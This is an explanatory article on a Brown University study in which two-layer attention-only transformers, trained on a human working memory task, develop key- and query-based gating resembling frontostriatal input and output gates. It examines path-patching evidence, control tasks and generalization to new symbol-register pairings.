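# Transformers and frontostriatal gating: the Brown University study by Traylor, Merullo, Frank and Pavlick

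## The study, the brain theory behind it, and how attention works

In 2024 four researchers at Brown University published a study of how very small transformers solve a working memory task that psychologists designed for people. Transformers are the kind of artificial neural network that underlies ChatGPT and other large language models. Working memory is the ability to hold a few items in mind briefly, and to use and update them while doing something. According to an influential theory, people manage such tasks with frontostriatal circuits, loops that link the frontal cortex with the striatum and the thalamus deeper in the brain. These circuits are thought to act as gates, controlling what enters working memory and which of its contents guide behaviour. Transformers have no such gates built in, and the researchers wanted to know whether training would produce them.

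The transformer developed gates, at least in function. One part of its attention mechanism came to control which items the network could retrieve later, and another part came to control which of those items it read when it had to answer. Control tasks added in 2026 showed that the gates appeared only when the training task required them.

Aaron Traylor and Jack Merullo were graduate students in the laboratory of Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist who works on language. Their co-author Michael Frank is a computational neuroscientist who had helped develop the gating theory almost twenty years earlier. According to *Carney researchers show that large language model AIs can reproduce mechanisms found…* (2024), from Brown's Carney Institute for Brain Science, the two laboratories began working together shortly after ChatGPT appeared, because Frank and Pavlick both suspected that a system so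 good at following a conversation must have some form of gating. The institute calls the network in the study "ChatGPT-like", but it resembles ChatGPT only in architecture, since the trained networks were tiny and learned a single memory task.

The work exists in two versions. Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory Tasks*, examined the inner workings of one successful network, then compared it with twenty more. They posted a preprint on 13 February 2024 and published a peer-reviewed version that year in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society's annual meeting. Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026) used the same title for a much longer manuscript, with the neuroscientist Aneri Soni as co-first author. It is dated 15 April 2026 and posted on the website of Frank's laboratory, with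 no journal listed.

### Why a memory needs gates

Frank illustrates gating with a text message. A friend writes that you need a dinner reservation for six, that Mary is gluten free, and that you should also get groceries for tomorrow. As you read, you store the dinner request separately from the grocery request. When you later choose a restaurant, you recall Mary's diet and ignore the groceries; in the shop, you do the reverse. Input gating controls whether a new item enters working memory and where it is stored. Output gating controls which stored item is retrieved to guide the current response.

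In recordings from monkeys, neurons in the prefrontal cortex keep firing through a delay after the thing to remember has vanished. According to the standard explanation, reviewed by Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly in *Computational Neuroscientific Models of Working Memory*, neurons that excite one another can sustain a pattern of activity that resists small disturbances. This stability helps you hold a phone number in your head in a noisy room, but it gets in the way when a new number should replace the old one. Making the memory easy to overwrite would let every distraction wipe it. A gate avoids both problems by switching the memory between being easy and hard to overwrite as the situation requires.

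Getting information out of working memory raises a similar problem. In one common experiment, a monkey stares at a central point while a light flashes to one side. The monkey must wait until the central point disappears before looking towards where the light was. Some prefrontal neurons hold the location throughout the wait, while others, in a deeper layer of the cortex, drive the eye movement at the end. Something has to stop the remembered location from triggering the movement too soon. Chatham, Frank and Badre (2014), in *Corticostriatal Output Gating during Selection from Working Memory*, make the general point that the contents of working memory are not all relevant to behaviour at the same moment, so a second gate, controlling output, would be useful.

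Engineers had arrived at the same pair of gates from another direction. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced long short-term memory, or LSTM, a recurrent network (one that carries its own past activity forward from step to step). Each of its memory cells follows two equations:

$$s(t) = s(t-1) + y_{in}(t)\,g(x(t))$$

$$y(t) = y_{out}(t)\,h(s(t))$$

Here *s* is the cell's content, *x* is the incoming signal, and *y* is the cell's output to the rest of the network. The fixed functions *g* and *h* keep the values within bounds. The two gates, *y*<sub>in</sub> and *y*<sub>out</sub>, take values between 0 and 1, and the network learns when to raise and lower them. When the input gate is at 0, the content stays the same regardless of incoming noise. Setting the output gate to 0 preserves the content but stops it from affecting the rest of the network. The cell as written can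 only add to its content, so Schmidhuber's group later introduced a third gate to clear old content.

The brain needs more than one gate for working memory, because opening a single gate to revise the dinner plan would also expose the grocery list to overwriting. This was a problem for an early proposal that dopamine, a chemical signal important in learning from reward, did the gating directly. Dopamine reaches nearly all of the prefrontal cortex, and the cells that release it fire much alike, so a burst would probably expose every item in working memory to overwriting at once. The basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, looked more promising. They connect with the frontal cortex through many parallel loops, and their accepted role in movement is to release one action while holding others back.

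### The PBWM model

Randall O'Reilly and Frank turned that idea into a working simulation, the prefrontal cortex basal ganglia working memory model (PBWM). In *Making working memory work* (2006), they explicitly target the homunculus, an inner executive that knows what to remember and when. Theories of working memory tended to assume such an executive, which left the intelligent part of the process unexplained. PBWM was an attempt to replace it with circuitry that learns.

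The model divides its prefrontal cortex into stripes, groups of neurons that can update separately, each of which serves as one memory address. At rest, the output neurons of the basal ganglia fire steadily and inhibit the thalamus, so the loop between the thalamus and the cortex stays quiet and every stripe keeps its contents. When a new item arrives, "Go" and "NoGo" neurons in the striatum compete to determine whether each stripe updates. If the Go neurons for a stripe win, they suppress the inhibitory output, which frees the thalamus to excite that stripe, and the new item replaces the old one. If the NoGo neurons win, the inhibition continues and the stripe keeps the old item. The Go signal only allows the stripe to update, while the content of the new item comes from the cortex.

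Hazy and colleagues explain that stripes are fairly large because the output nuclei of the basal ganglia have orders of magnitude fewer neurons than the frontal cortex, so large groups of cortical neurons must share a gate. By contrast, an LSTM network usually gives each memory cell its own gates.

In PBWM, dopamine signals train the gates. One component of the model, the critic, learns to predict reward and sends out these signals when results are better or worse than predicted. The signals make the gating neurons in the striatum, the actor, more or less likely to repeat a gating decision. Storing an item brings no immediate reward. The benefit comes some steps later, if the item proves useful, and by then the model has made many other decisions across several stripes. Working out which decisions contributed to the reward is called credit assignment, and O'Reilly and Frank designed the learning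 rule to solve this problem across time and stripes at once.

One of their benchmarks, the 1-2-AX task, shows why updating has to be selective. Letters and digits appear one at a time. If the last digit was a 1, the target is an A followed by an X; if it was a 2, the target is a B followed by a Y. The network must keep the digit in memory while it updates the letters. Another benchmark, SIR-2 (for store, ignore, recall), is closer to the task that the transformers later learned. It has two memories, each with its own store cue and recall cue. A symbol that arrives with a store cue goes into the corresponding memory, while one that arrives with an ignore cue changes neither. When a recall cue appears, the network must produce the symbol held in the corresponding memory. The network has to track which symbol went into which memory, because knowing which symbols appeared recently is not enough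 to determine the answer.

According to the Carney Institute, most networks trained by standard methods did much worse than PBWM on these tests, while LSTM sometimes matched it and sometimes did worse. The institute is Frank's own, but its acknowledgment that LSTM sometimes did as well makes the summary more credible. LSTM also uses gates, but they do not copy the basal ganglia, so its results suggest that PBWM's advantage over the other networks came more from having gates than from the biological detail. PBWM's margin was widest when either memory could hold any symbol, and it largely disappeared when each memory had its own symbols. Soni and colleagues later borrowed this contrast for their control tasks.

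Researchers first used these models to explain how working memory is possible, and later to explain why it is so limited. People can hold about three or four items. In 2024 Soni and Frank found that simulated networks with few stripes and the ability to chunk, meaning to store several items together at some cost in precision, outperformed networks with a stripe for every item, even though more stripes would be expected to increase capacity. Their explanation is again credit assignment. Each extra stripe adds another place where an item could be stored and from which it might have to be retrieved. The network has to learn storage and retrieval at the same time, and a good storage policy appears useless until the network can retrieve what it stored. On this view, the difficulty of managing memory limits capacity more than storage space does.

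A transformer is an interesting test case because it keeps the whole input available, so short sequences pose no storage problem. If gating exists because storage is scarce, a transformer has no use for it, but if gating exists to keep items apart and find the right one, it should still be useful. The 2024 paper's question was looser and concerned "cognitive branching", the ability to pursue one goal while dealing with others. The 2026 manuscript sets out to test the management theory.

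The theory has had to account for networks that work without gates. Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut showed in 2004 and 2006 that a plain recurrent network could learn to make coffee or tea in a simulated kitchen and to repeat short lists in order, with human-like errors, after hundreds of thousands of training trials. Hazy and colleagues reply that such networks capture automatic, heavily practised behaviour, while gating supports the controlled behaviour that new or difficult tasks demand. This reply is reasonable, but it narrows the theory. It also makes the transformer result less predictable, because a transformer that goes through 100,000 sequences of one task sixty times has had a great deal of practice and might have been expected to manage without gates.

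### The task people did

The human version of the task is the reference-back-2 task, which Rachel Rac-Lubashevsky designed in Frank's laboratory. It builds on her earlier single-memory task and on the 2006 simulations. Symbols appear one at a time, and each belongs to one of two roles, such as "letter" and "number", or two colours. For every symbol, the participant judges whether it matches the one last stored for that role. A cue also tells the participant whether to store the new symbol as the reference for that role or ignore it and keep the old one.

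Suppose the roles are blue and red, and memory starts with C for blue and L for red. A run of trials could go like this.

| Symbol | Cue | Compare with | Correct answer | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue R | ignore | C | different | blue C, red L |
| red K | store | L | different | blue C, red K |
| red C | ignore | K | different | blue C, red K |
| blue C | store | C | same | blue C, red K |
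| blue K | store | C | different | blue K, red K |

In the third row, C is in memory but under the wrong colour, so a participant who relied on familiarity alone would wrongly answer "same". The same problem arises with K in the fifth row. To avoid this mistake, a participant needs role-addressable memory, which stores each item under its role so that the role can be used to find it later. The two gates have to work independently because, as in the first row, the participant must keep an ignored symbol out of memory but still read memory to answer.

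Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank (2021), in *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating*, gave the task to 30 people while recording EEG, the electrical activity that reaches the scalp. They studied switches, which are trials where a gate needed a different setting from the trial before. Responses slowed when the input gate, the output gate or the response itself had to change, and each kind of switch caused its own delay. The researchers could decode from the EEG both the category of the item in memory and the response, each around the time the corresponding gate was switching. These results fit well with the theory that the gates are separate operations. They are weaker evidence about where in the brain those operations take place, because scalp electrodes pick up activity in the cortex far better than in deep structures such as the striatum.

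Brain imaging can measure activity deeper in the brain, but ordinary scanners get a poor signal from these structures, partly because they contain iron. In 2025, a group using a much stronger 7-tesla MRI scanner reported finding no striatal activity for gate opening, which is when Go neurons should fire according to PBWM. The researchers add that their contrast, the difference in activity between two kinds of trial, does not fully capture the gate in PBWM. The result is therefore some evidence against the theory's claim that the gate opens in the striatum, but it does not refute the model.

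Hazy and colleagues, who developed PBWM, raise a similar possibility themselves. Based on how the thalamus connects to the layers of the cortex, they suggest that the basal ganglia may act mainly on output gating, while a route through the thalamus that bypasses them may control what enters memory. They call the idea relatively unexplored in simulations, and they list whether gating is present in the brain at all among the unresolved questions. The transformer study therefore draws its comparison with a theory of the brain that has considerable support but whose anatomy is still disputed. The functional distinction between storing information and reading it out is better supported than the claim that the striatum controls both.

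### Queries, keys and values

Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or other symbols, and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. Attention moves information between positions in the sequence. The network multiplies the vector at each position by matrices of learned weights to produce three more vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The query represents the information to retrieve for that position, the key is matched against queries, and the value is the information passed on when a query matches the key. In a filing room, the query would be the request slip, the key the label on a folder, and the value the papers inside.

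To update position *i*, the network compares the query there with the key at every position *j* up to and including *i*. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results, which gives a large number when the vectors point the same way. A function called the softmax then turns these scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,v_j$$

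Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. The output *o*<sub>i</sub>, a weighted mixture of the values, is added to the representation at position *i*. The formula in both versions of the Brown paper is shorter, with just the product of query and key in place of *a*<sub>ij</sub>. The softmax matters for gating, though, because it makes all the weights positive, makes them sum to one, and exaggerates differences between scores. If three positions have scaled scores of 4, 1 and 0, their weights are about 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 percent. A position whose key clearly matches the query gets nearly all the weight, and one whose key matches badly contributes almost nothing, whatever its value vector contains.

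A transformer runs several such operations side by side, called attention heads, and stacks them in layers. In the first layer, the key for a symbol can reflect only the symbol itself and its place in the sequence. The first layer's attention can then bring in information from neighbouring tokens, such as the cue to store or ignore and the name of the role. The second layer's key at the symbol's position can therefore represent "a stored symbol, under blue", and a later query can match that key specifically.

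Traylor and colleagues saw this mechanism as a natural place for gates to form. How the model constructs a key would determine whether an item can be found later and under which role, as an input gate does. How it constructs a query would determine which role to look under, as an output gate does. They compare the key itself to a PBWM stripe, an address that later processing can find.

Attention and gating correspond less closely than the shared vocabulary implies. When a stripe updates, it loses the old item, but a transformer keeps every symbol and its vectors in the sequence, including symbols that it ignores or that later ones have replaced. In a transformer, a closed input gate can therefore only mean a key that no query matches, and replacing one blue letter with another can only mean that the network learns to prefer the most recent of several keys that encode "blue".

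## Evidence from altering signals inside one trained network

Traylor and colleagues rewrote the reference-back-2 task as text to train a transformer on it. Each trial consists of four tokens: an instruction (store or ignore), a register, a symbol and an answer. The register, Reg0 or Reg1, replaces the colours or categories of the human version. Either register can hold any symbol, and the two instructions are equally common. The network must predict each trial's answer from that trial's first three tokens and all earlier trials, including their correct answers.

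The short sequence below illustrates this format. We assume that both registers start with symbols that do not appear in the sequence. The last trial is the probe, whose answer we want to explain. Its instruction does not matter because it takes effect only after the answer.

| Trial | Instruction | Register | Symbol | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | store | Reg0 | Sym2 | different |
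| 2 | store | Reg0 | Sym5 | different |
| 3 | store | Reg1 | Sym3 | different |
| 4 | ignore | Reg1 | Sym5 | different |
| Probe | either | Reg0 | Sym5 | same |

The real sequences had ten trials each. The researchers generated 100,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for the final test. Training went through the full training set 60 times, for a total of 6 million sequences and 60 million answers. The training signal depended only on the answers, not on predictions of which symbol or instruction would come next. Soni and colleagues compare this to how the frontostriatal models receive reward.

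A network could do fairly well on this task without tracking the registers. "Different" is correct about twice as often as "same", so always giving that answer would score about 66 percent. The best shortcut the researchers tried, which scored 80 percent, was to answer "same" whenever another trial had stored the same symbol in the same register. This rule fails when a newer symbol has replaced the old one, so a network has to handle replaced symbols to score 100 percent. If the probe above were Reg0 Sym2, the rule would give "same" because of trial 1, although register 0 now holds Sym5. The published recall of 0.85 appears to be an average over the two answers. If so, the rule gives the right answer on nearly every "same" trial and the wrong one on about three in ten "different" trials.

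According to the task description, each register starts with a symbol that the network does not see. But in the example that Traylor and colleagues print, the answer to the first trial for register 1 is "same", which no network could reliably work out from the earlier part of the sequence. The test data therefore probably differ from the printed example in this respect.

### The network

The transformer has two layers, numbered 0 and 1, with two attention heads in each. It has no multilayer perceptrons, the blocks of artificial neurons that follow each attention layer in a full-size transformer and process every position separately. It also lacks layer normalization, a step that rescales the vectors between layers. The network represents the order of the tokens by adding a vector specific to each position to the vector for the token there.

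Elhage, Nanda and colleagues studied attention-only networks of this size in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) because they could work out what attention heads did but had made much less progress with multilayer perceptrons. They called leaving out the perceptrons a very dramatic simplification. They also showed that a head in a single layer can only match individual tokens, so the Brown network needs its second layer to search for a symbol together with its register and instruction.

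The Brown researchers tried a small range of training settings and picked a network that reached 100 percent accuracy on the test sequences, so the solution they analysed may not be typical.

### Path patching

Attention weights are easy to read off a network, but they are weak evidence about causes, because a head can attend to a position without affecting the answer. The researchers therefore used path patching, which replaces one internal signal with its counterpart from a slightly altered input. The method comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how the language model GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) sets it out as four runs of the network. Applied to the memory task, they are:

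1. Run the network on the original, "clean" sequence and save all its internal signals.
2. Change one token, such as a store to an ignore, and run the network on this altered sequence, again saving the signals.
3. Run the clean sequence again, but insert the altered outputs of the sender, which in the Brown study is always the pair of heads in layer 0. Let the network recompute the receiver, which is either the layer-1 keys of one trial or the layer-1 query at the probe.
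4. Run the clean sequence a last time, replacing only the receiver with the version from step 3, and read the new answer.

The last run uses the original tokens and changes only the chosen keys or query. If the network gives the answer for the altered sequence, the change must have acted through those keys or that query. Editing the text alone could not show this, because changing a token can affect keys, queries and values at once.

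### How the network finds the right trial

The heads in layer 0 direct 85.8 percent of their attention to the relevant tokens of the same trial and 14.2 percent to other trials. As a result, the vector at a symbol's position comes to represent the whole combination, such as "store, Reg0, Sym5". The network makes a second copy of this representation at the answer's position, which Traylor and colleagues judged to be a quirk of training that did not affect their analysis.

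Layer 1 then searches these combinations. When the network has to answer, the heads in layer 1 place 70.2 percent of their attention on the trial that last stored a symbol in the probe's register, which is trial 2 in the example.

The keys determine which trials the search can find. Store and ignore trials are equally common, but keys from store trials receive 86.8 percent of layer-1 attention, while keys from ignore trials receive 0.4 percent. Keys that match the probe's register receive 92.5 percent, compared with 3.3 percent for keys that do not. The first pair of figures adds up to 87.2 percent and the second to 95.8 percent, so the pairs evidently cover different sets of positions. Subtracting a figure in one pair from a figure in the other would therefore not show, for example, how much attention goes to outdated trials.

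An ignore trial can also show what a register holds, because an answer of "same" means that the ignored symbol matches the stored one. The network receives these earlier answers as input and could have used them, but the low figure for ignore trials suggests that it instead relies on the trial that stored the symbol.

The query determines which register the network searches for. When the researchers changed the probe's register and patched only the query, attention moved to the other register's stored trial. Changing the probe's instruction or symbol in the same way did not move it. A network could have solved part of the task differently, by finding every earlier occurrence of the probe's symbol and then checking its register. In the example, that search would find both the stored Sym5 in trial 2 and the ignored one in trial 4.

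In the brain theory's terms, the keys act as an input gate and the query acts as an output gate.

This arrangement resembles the best-known mechanism in small transformers. Elhage and colleagues found that two-layer networks trained on ordinary text develop "induction heads", which continue a pattern that has appeared before. Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a head in layer 0 marks the earlier "athan" as following an "N", and a head in layer 1 searches for whatever followed "N" last time. In both networks, layer 0 attaches context to a token, and layer 1 uses that context to find the token. Instead of the preceding token, the Brown network attaches the item's role and whether the item should be available at all.

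### Changing one signal at a time

If this account is right, patching should have the following effects on the example, where the unaltered network reads trial 2 and answers "same".

| Change to the input | Signal patched | Trial the network should read | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 2: store becomes ignore | keys of trial 2 | trial 1 (Sym2) | different |
| Trial 2: Reg0 becomes Reg1 | keys of trial 2 | trial 1 (Sym2) | different |
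| Trial 1: Reg0 becomes Reg1 | keys of trial 1 | trial 2 (Sym5) | same |
| Probe: Reg0 becomes Reg1 | query at the probe | trial 3 (Sym3) | different |

Closing the input gate on trial 2 makes the network use Sym2, which it had treated as replaced. Moving trial 2 to the other register has the same effect, because a search for register 0 no longer finds it. Changing trial 1 makes no difference while trial 2 supersedes it. Changing the query involves both gates, because register 1 has a stored Sym3 and a more recent but ignored Sym5. If the network read Sym5, it would wrongly answer "same".

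The researchers tested all these kinds of patches on sequences from their test set. Soni and colleagues report that the prediction changed in the expected direction in 100 percent of cases, which they attribute to the task being simple and free of noise. Attention also shifted as predicted. For instance, the original stored trial received 74.1 percent of the attention before the query patch, and attention then moved to the trial stored in the other register. No change to the query made the network attend to an ignored trial.

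A perfect score is less impressive because the network has only two answers to choose from. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls inserting altered signals into a clean run "noising", and explains that it identifies the signals that the original behaviour needed. A patch that simply broke the mechanism might also turn "same" into "different". The shifts in attention count against this explanation, and so does another case that Traylor and colleagues report. They redirected the query to the other register, but also made that register's stored symbol match the probe, which in the example would mean replacing Sym3 in trial 3 with Sym5. The network answered "same", while a broken comparison that always came out as "different" would have given the wrong answer.

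A stricter test would replace everything outside the proposed mechanism and check that the network still behaves as before. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) did this for induction heads in a two-layer attention-only network trained on web text. The standard explanation accounted for only 28.2 percent of the heads' effect on the network's predictions. Allowing information to reach the heads by a few more routes raised this to 48.6 percent. The memory task is far cleaner than web text, so the gating account might do much better, but the Brown researchers report no such test. Their 100 percent result shows that changing the keys or the query is enough to change the answer as predicted, but not that the account covers everything the network does to reach an answer.

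The account does not explain how the network selects the newest symbol. Trials 1 and 2 both have keys that represent "store, Reg0", yet the patches show that trial 1 affects the answer only when trial 2 is excluded. A plausible explanation is that position vectors give later keys slightly higher scores with the query, which the softmax can turn into a large difference in attention. Neither version of the paper examines how this selection works, although it is the network's substitute for overwriting a stripe in PBWM.

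### The missing comparison

After finding trial 2, the network still has to determine whether that trial's symbol matches the probe's, and the patching experiments do not explain how it does this. As Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out, path patching identifies which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, but not what those parts compute.

The published architecture implies that the mechanism described so far could not complete the task, so the gap is larger than a missing detail. The argument, which appears in neither version of the paper, starts from a result by Elhage and colleagues. In an attention-only network with its attention weights held fixed, the output is a linear function of the input tokens, so each token adds its own contribution regardless of the others.

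Suppose that the layer-1 attention weights depended only on instructions, registers and positions, and never on which symbols were involved. Suppose also that layer 0 carried only each trial's own content. Now vary just two things, the probe's symbol *p* and the stored symbol *s*. The score that decides between the answers would have the form

$$\text{score}(p, s) = f(p) + g(s)$$

with "same" as the answer when the score is above zero and "different" when it is below. The functions *f* and *g* can be as complicated as you like. For any two symbols *a* and *b*, the network needs

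$$f(a) + g(a) > 0, \qquad f(b) + g(b) > 0$$

$$f(a) + g(b) < 0, \qquad f(b) + g(a) < 0$$

Adding the two conditions for "same" gives *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) + *g*(*a*) + *g*(*b*) > 0, while adding the two for "different" gives the same sum but less than zero. These cannot both be true, so no score of this form can test whether two symbols are equal. The real network answers correctly every time, so at least one of the suppositions must be false. The effect of the probe's symbol must depend on the stored symbol in a way that the gating account omits.

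Elhage and colleagues observed a similar limit in one-layer networks trained on text. If a single head makes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely, it must also make the incorrect phrases "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

In an ordinary transformer, the multilayer perceptrons could make the comparison. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) gives a construction for comparing two numbers: attention fetches both, the network subtracts one from the other, and the perceptron outputs 1 only if the difference is zero. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, built a perceptron by hand that judges whether two symbols are the same with just four hidden neurons. If *u* and *v* are the sums of the entries in the two symbols' vectors, it computes

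$$|u + v| - \rho\,|u - v|$$

where *ρ* is a large positive number. Identical symbols make the second term vanish, which leaves a positive score. Different symbols nearly always make the second term win, and the larger *ρ* is, the rarer the exceptions. The absolute values are essential here, because they make the effect of one symbol depend on the other.

The Brown network has no perceptrons, but this does not rule out a comparison. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, proved that attention heads can reproduce a perceptron layer, given a suitable activation function and a slightly unusual rule about which positions can attend to which. Their construction uses one head per hidden neuron. The Brown network has only four heads, which also have to gather the trials and find the right one, so it may well use a method that needs fewer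 heads.

The query may contain the probe's symbol as well as its register. The keys already contain the stored symbols, so a matching symbol could raise the stored trial's score and draw a little more attention to it. The network could then read the answer from the amount of attention. Changing the probe's symbol in the patching tests did not affect attention, but that may not rule this out. Soni and colleagues state that the sender in their patches was always the pair of layer-0 heads. The probe's register has to pass through those heads to reach the position where the query forms, but the probe's symbol is already at that position and can enter the query directly. If the researchers used their usual sender for this test as well, the patch would have left the direct route untouched.

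For the queries of induction heads, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that the direct route alone accounted for 48.7 percent of the effect. Adding the route through layer 0 at the same position raised this to 72.6 percent.

Layer 0 might also contribute to the comparison, since 14.2 percent of its attention goes to other trials. One of its heads could detect that the probe's symbol had occurred earlier. That signal would not be enough by itself, because in the example the ignored Sym5 in trial 4 would trigger it just as the stored Sym5 in trial 2 would. But layer 1 could combine the signal with information from the correct register.

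Patching the probe's symbol directly into the layer-1 query would show whether the network uses the direct route. Neither result would undermine the evidence that keys and queries control which trial the network reads. But if the network does use the direct route, the description of the output gate would change, because the query would help compare the symbols as well as select the register.

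## Evidence from comparing many networks and training tasks

The patching results come from a single network. To find out how typical its solution was, the researchers trained 20 more networks with the same settings and amount of data, changing only the random starting weights. Soni and colleagues report that five networks answered the whole test set correctly. The other 15 scored between 94 and 99.99 percent, with a mean of 97.72 percent.

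Even the weakest of these networks did far better than the shortcut, which scores 80 percent. A network that scored 99.99 percent also counted as imperfect, though it got only one answer in 10,000 wrong.

### Looking for the same gates in each network

The researchers scored networks on two of their patching tests, which they call gating subtasks. For input gating, they changed the instruction from store to ignore on the trial that stored the relevant symbol, and patched only that trial's keys. For output gating, they changed the probe's register and patched only the query. They used the test examples where the change reverses the correct answer, and counted a success whenever the network switched to the new answer. A network whose answers did not depend on the patched signal would score close to zero rather than 50 percent.

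Three of the five perfect networks reached 100 percent on both subtasks less than halfway through training. None of the 15 imperfect networks did, and some scored as low as 49 percent, which under the scoring rule means that the patch worked about half the time. Such a network may use the patched signal only in some situations. Some of the successes may also come from the patch disrupting whatever method the network uses.

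If early success on the subtasks were unrelated to perfect accuracy, the three early networks would all be among the five perfect ones with a probability of 1 in 114. Coincidence is therefore unlikely, although the researchers give no formal criterion for "early". They also plot training curves for only ten networks, the five perfect ones and five chosen at random from the rest.

Two of the perfect networks did not readily pass the subtasks. Either gates can form late, or a network can solve the whole task without the mechanism the subtasks measure.

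As Traylor and colleagues acknowledge, a network can pass only if it gates in the same way as the first one. For example, a network could attend to ignored trials but give them value vectors that carry no information. It would have a working input gate, because ignored symbols would have no effect on its answers, but it would probably fail the input-gating subtask, which changes only the keys. A low score is therefore good evidence that a network lacks the first network's mechanism, but much weaker evidence that it has no gates.

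### Sudden learning

In many networks, both perfect and imperfect, the training loss (a measure of how wrong the predictions are) dropped sharply, and accuracy on both subtasks rose steeply at about the same time. Soni and colleagues interpret this as the network suddenly learning to gate. Networks without such a clear drop took longer to fit the task and did not reach high subtask scores.

The timing fits this interpretation, but the networks may have learned gating earlier and improved suddenly only when they learned to compare symbols, a step the gating account doesn't explain. To pass a subtask, a network has to read the right trial and then compare that trial's symbol with the probe's. A network that could find the right trial but not compare symbols would do badly on the task and on both subtasks. Measuring how much attention the correct trial receives throughout training would help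 distinguish the two explanations.

Soni and colleagues see a parallel with earlier work on people and simulated brains. Frank and Badre (2011), in *Mechanisms of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Corticostriatal Circuits 1*, modelled a task in which people learned by trial and error which of three buttons to press for each of 18 pictures. Each picture combined one of three shapes, one of three orientations and one of two colours. People could memorize all 18 answers, but in one version of the task they could use a simpler rule, because the colour determined whether only the shape or only the orientation mattered.

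The simulated networks had built-in gates and could learn a rule in which colour determined whether they read out shape or orientation. Frank and Badre calculated how strongly each network's connections supported this rule. Across 25 networks with different starting weights, this measure correlated closely with final accuracy (r = 0.86). The transformer papers similarly claim that networks with better gates do better on the task, but they give no correlation for their 20 networks.

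The parallel with sudden learning is looser. According to Soni and colleagues, people who learn the rule also show a sharp decrease in loss when they discover it. Frank and Badre instead estimated, from each person's choices, how much that person was relying on a rule of this kind. The estimate rose rapidly in some people, but in others it rose late or only partly. Frank and Badre add that accuracy can lag behind even a rapid rise, because people still have to learn which button goes with each shape or orientation.

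Their simulated networks showed the same lag. In one set of simulations, networks that could use the rule began to show signs of using it after about 150 trials but had no reliable accuracy advantage until about trial 300. In the transformers, gating scores and task performance improved together.

### Training tasks that do not need gates

Gates could simply result from the transformer's design, since attention always matches queries against keys. To test this, Soni and colleagues trained networks on two split-set controls, easier versions of the task in which each register has its own symbols. They took the idea for these controls from the 2006 PBWM simulations.

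The two controls differ in where the ignored symbols come from. In the ignore-integrated version, they come from the same sets as the stored ones, so the network still has to use the instruction. In the ignore-separated version, they come from a set of their own, so the network can learn which symbols never matter.

| Training task | Symbols for each register | Ignored symbols | Input gating | Output gating |
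|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full task | shared | same as stored symbols | learned | learned |
| Ignore-integrated | separate | same as stored symbols | learned | not learned |
| Ignore-separated | separate | a set of their own | not learned | not learned |

The results match the predictions. Networks passed the input-gating subtask only when their training task required them to distinguish "store" from "ignore" instructions, and they passed the output-gating subtask only when the registers in that task shared symbols.

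In the ignore-separated task, an ignored symbol can never match one the network has stored, so "different" is the right answer on almost every ignore trial. This makes the task very easy, and networks learned it very quickly.

The controls test only whether a network depends on the instruction and register tokens. If Sym5 appears only with register 0, the symbol is enough to identify the register. A network could use the probe's symbol to search for the latest stored item from the same set, which would be a form of output gating. Patching a different register into the query would not affect that search, so the network would fail the subtask despite using output gating. The failures therefore do not prove that these networks could not select among stored items.

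Training did not produce gates based on the register token when the network could manage without them. The token was present on every trial and was just as informative as the symbol. It was arguably also easier to use, because there were only two registers to distinguish but dozens of symbols. Although attention makes this kind of gate possible, a network learns it only when the training task requires it.

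### New pairings of symbols and registers

A network with role-addressable memory should be able to store any symbol under any register. For example, it should be able to store Sym5 under register 1 even if it has only ever seen Sym5 with register 0. To test this, Soni and colleagues withheld some symbols from one of the registers during training, choosing the register at random for each symbol. They then evaluated the networks on sequences that mixed familiar and new pairings.

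| Training task | Accuracy on new pairings | Accuracy on familiar pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Full task, 5% of symbols held out | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Full task, 60% of symbols held out | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Ignore-integrated control | 77.2% | 94.6% |
| Ignore-separated control | 88.6% | 80.8% |

The networks trained on the full task developed gates and handled new pairings well. The control networks had performed perfectly on their own training tasks but did much worse on the new pairings, scoring 77.2 percent. That is a poor result if the new sequences had the same balance of answers as the original data, because always answering "different" would then score about 66 percent.

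With 5 percent of symbols held out, each register appeared with 49 symbols in training, and with 60 percent held out, it appeared with 35. These numbers fit a pool of 50 symbols in which each held-out symbol is missing from only one register. The 5 percent condition would then remove about two of the 100 possible register-symbol pairings, and the 60 percent condition would remove 30.

In the ignore-integrated control, each register had 25 symbols, so half of all pairings were missing. Soni and colleagues added the 60 percent condition in case the gap between 49 and 25 symbols explained the difference in generalization. That condition gave each register 35 symbols, which made the comparison fairer but still not equal, and the full-task networks still generalized much better.

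Even with 60 percent of symbols held out, 20 symbols appeared with both registers, so the training data showed that a symbol can move between them. The control networks' training data had no such examples. These networks may have generalized badly because they lacked gates, or because nothing in their training indicated that the new pairings should work like the old ones.

Soni and colleagues could reply that these explanations are closely connected, since by their account the sharing of symbols leads a network to develop output gates. A more direct test would be to train many networks on the same data, with the same pairings held out, and check whether those with higher subtask scores generalize better. Subtask scores varied enough between random starts in the 20 networks described above to make such a test possible.

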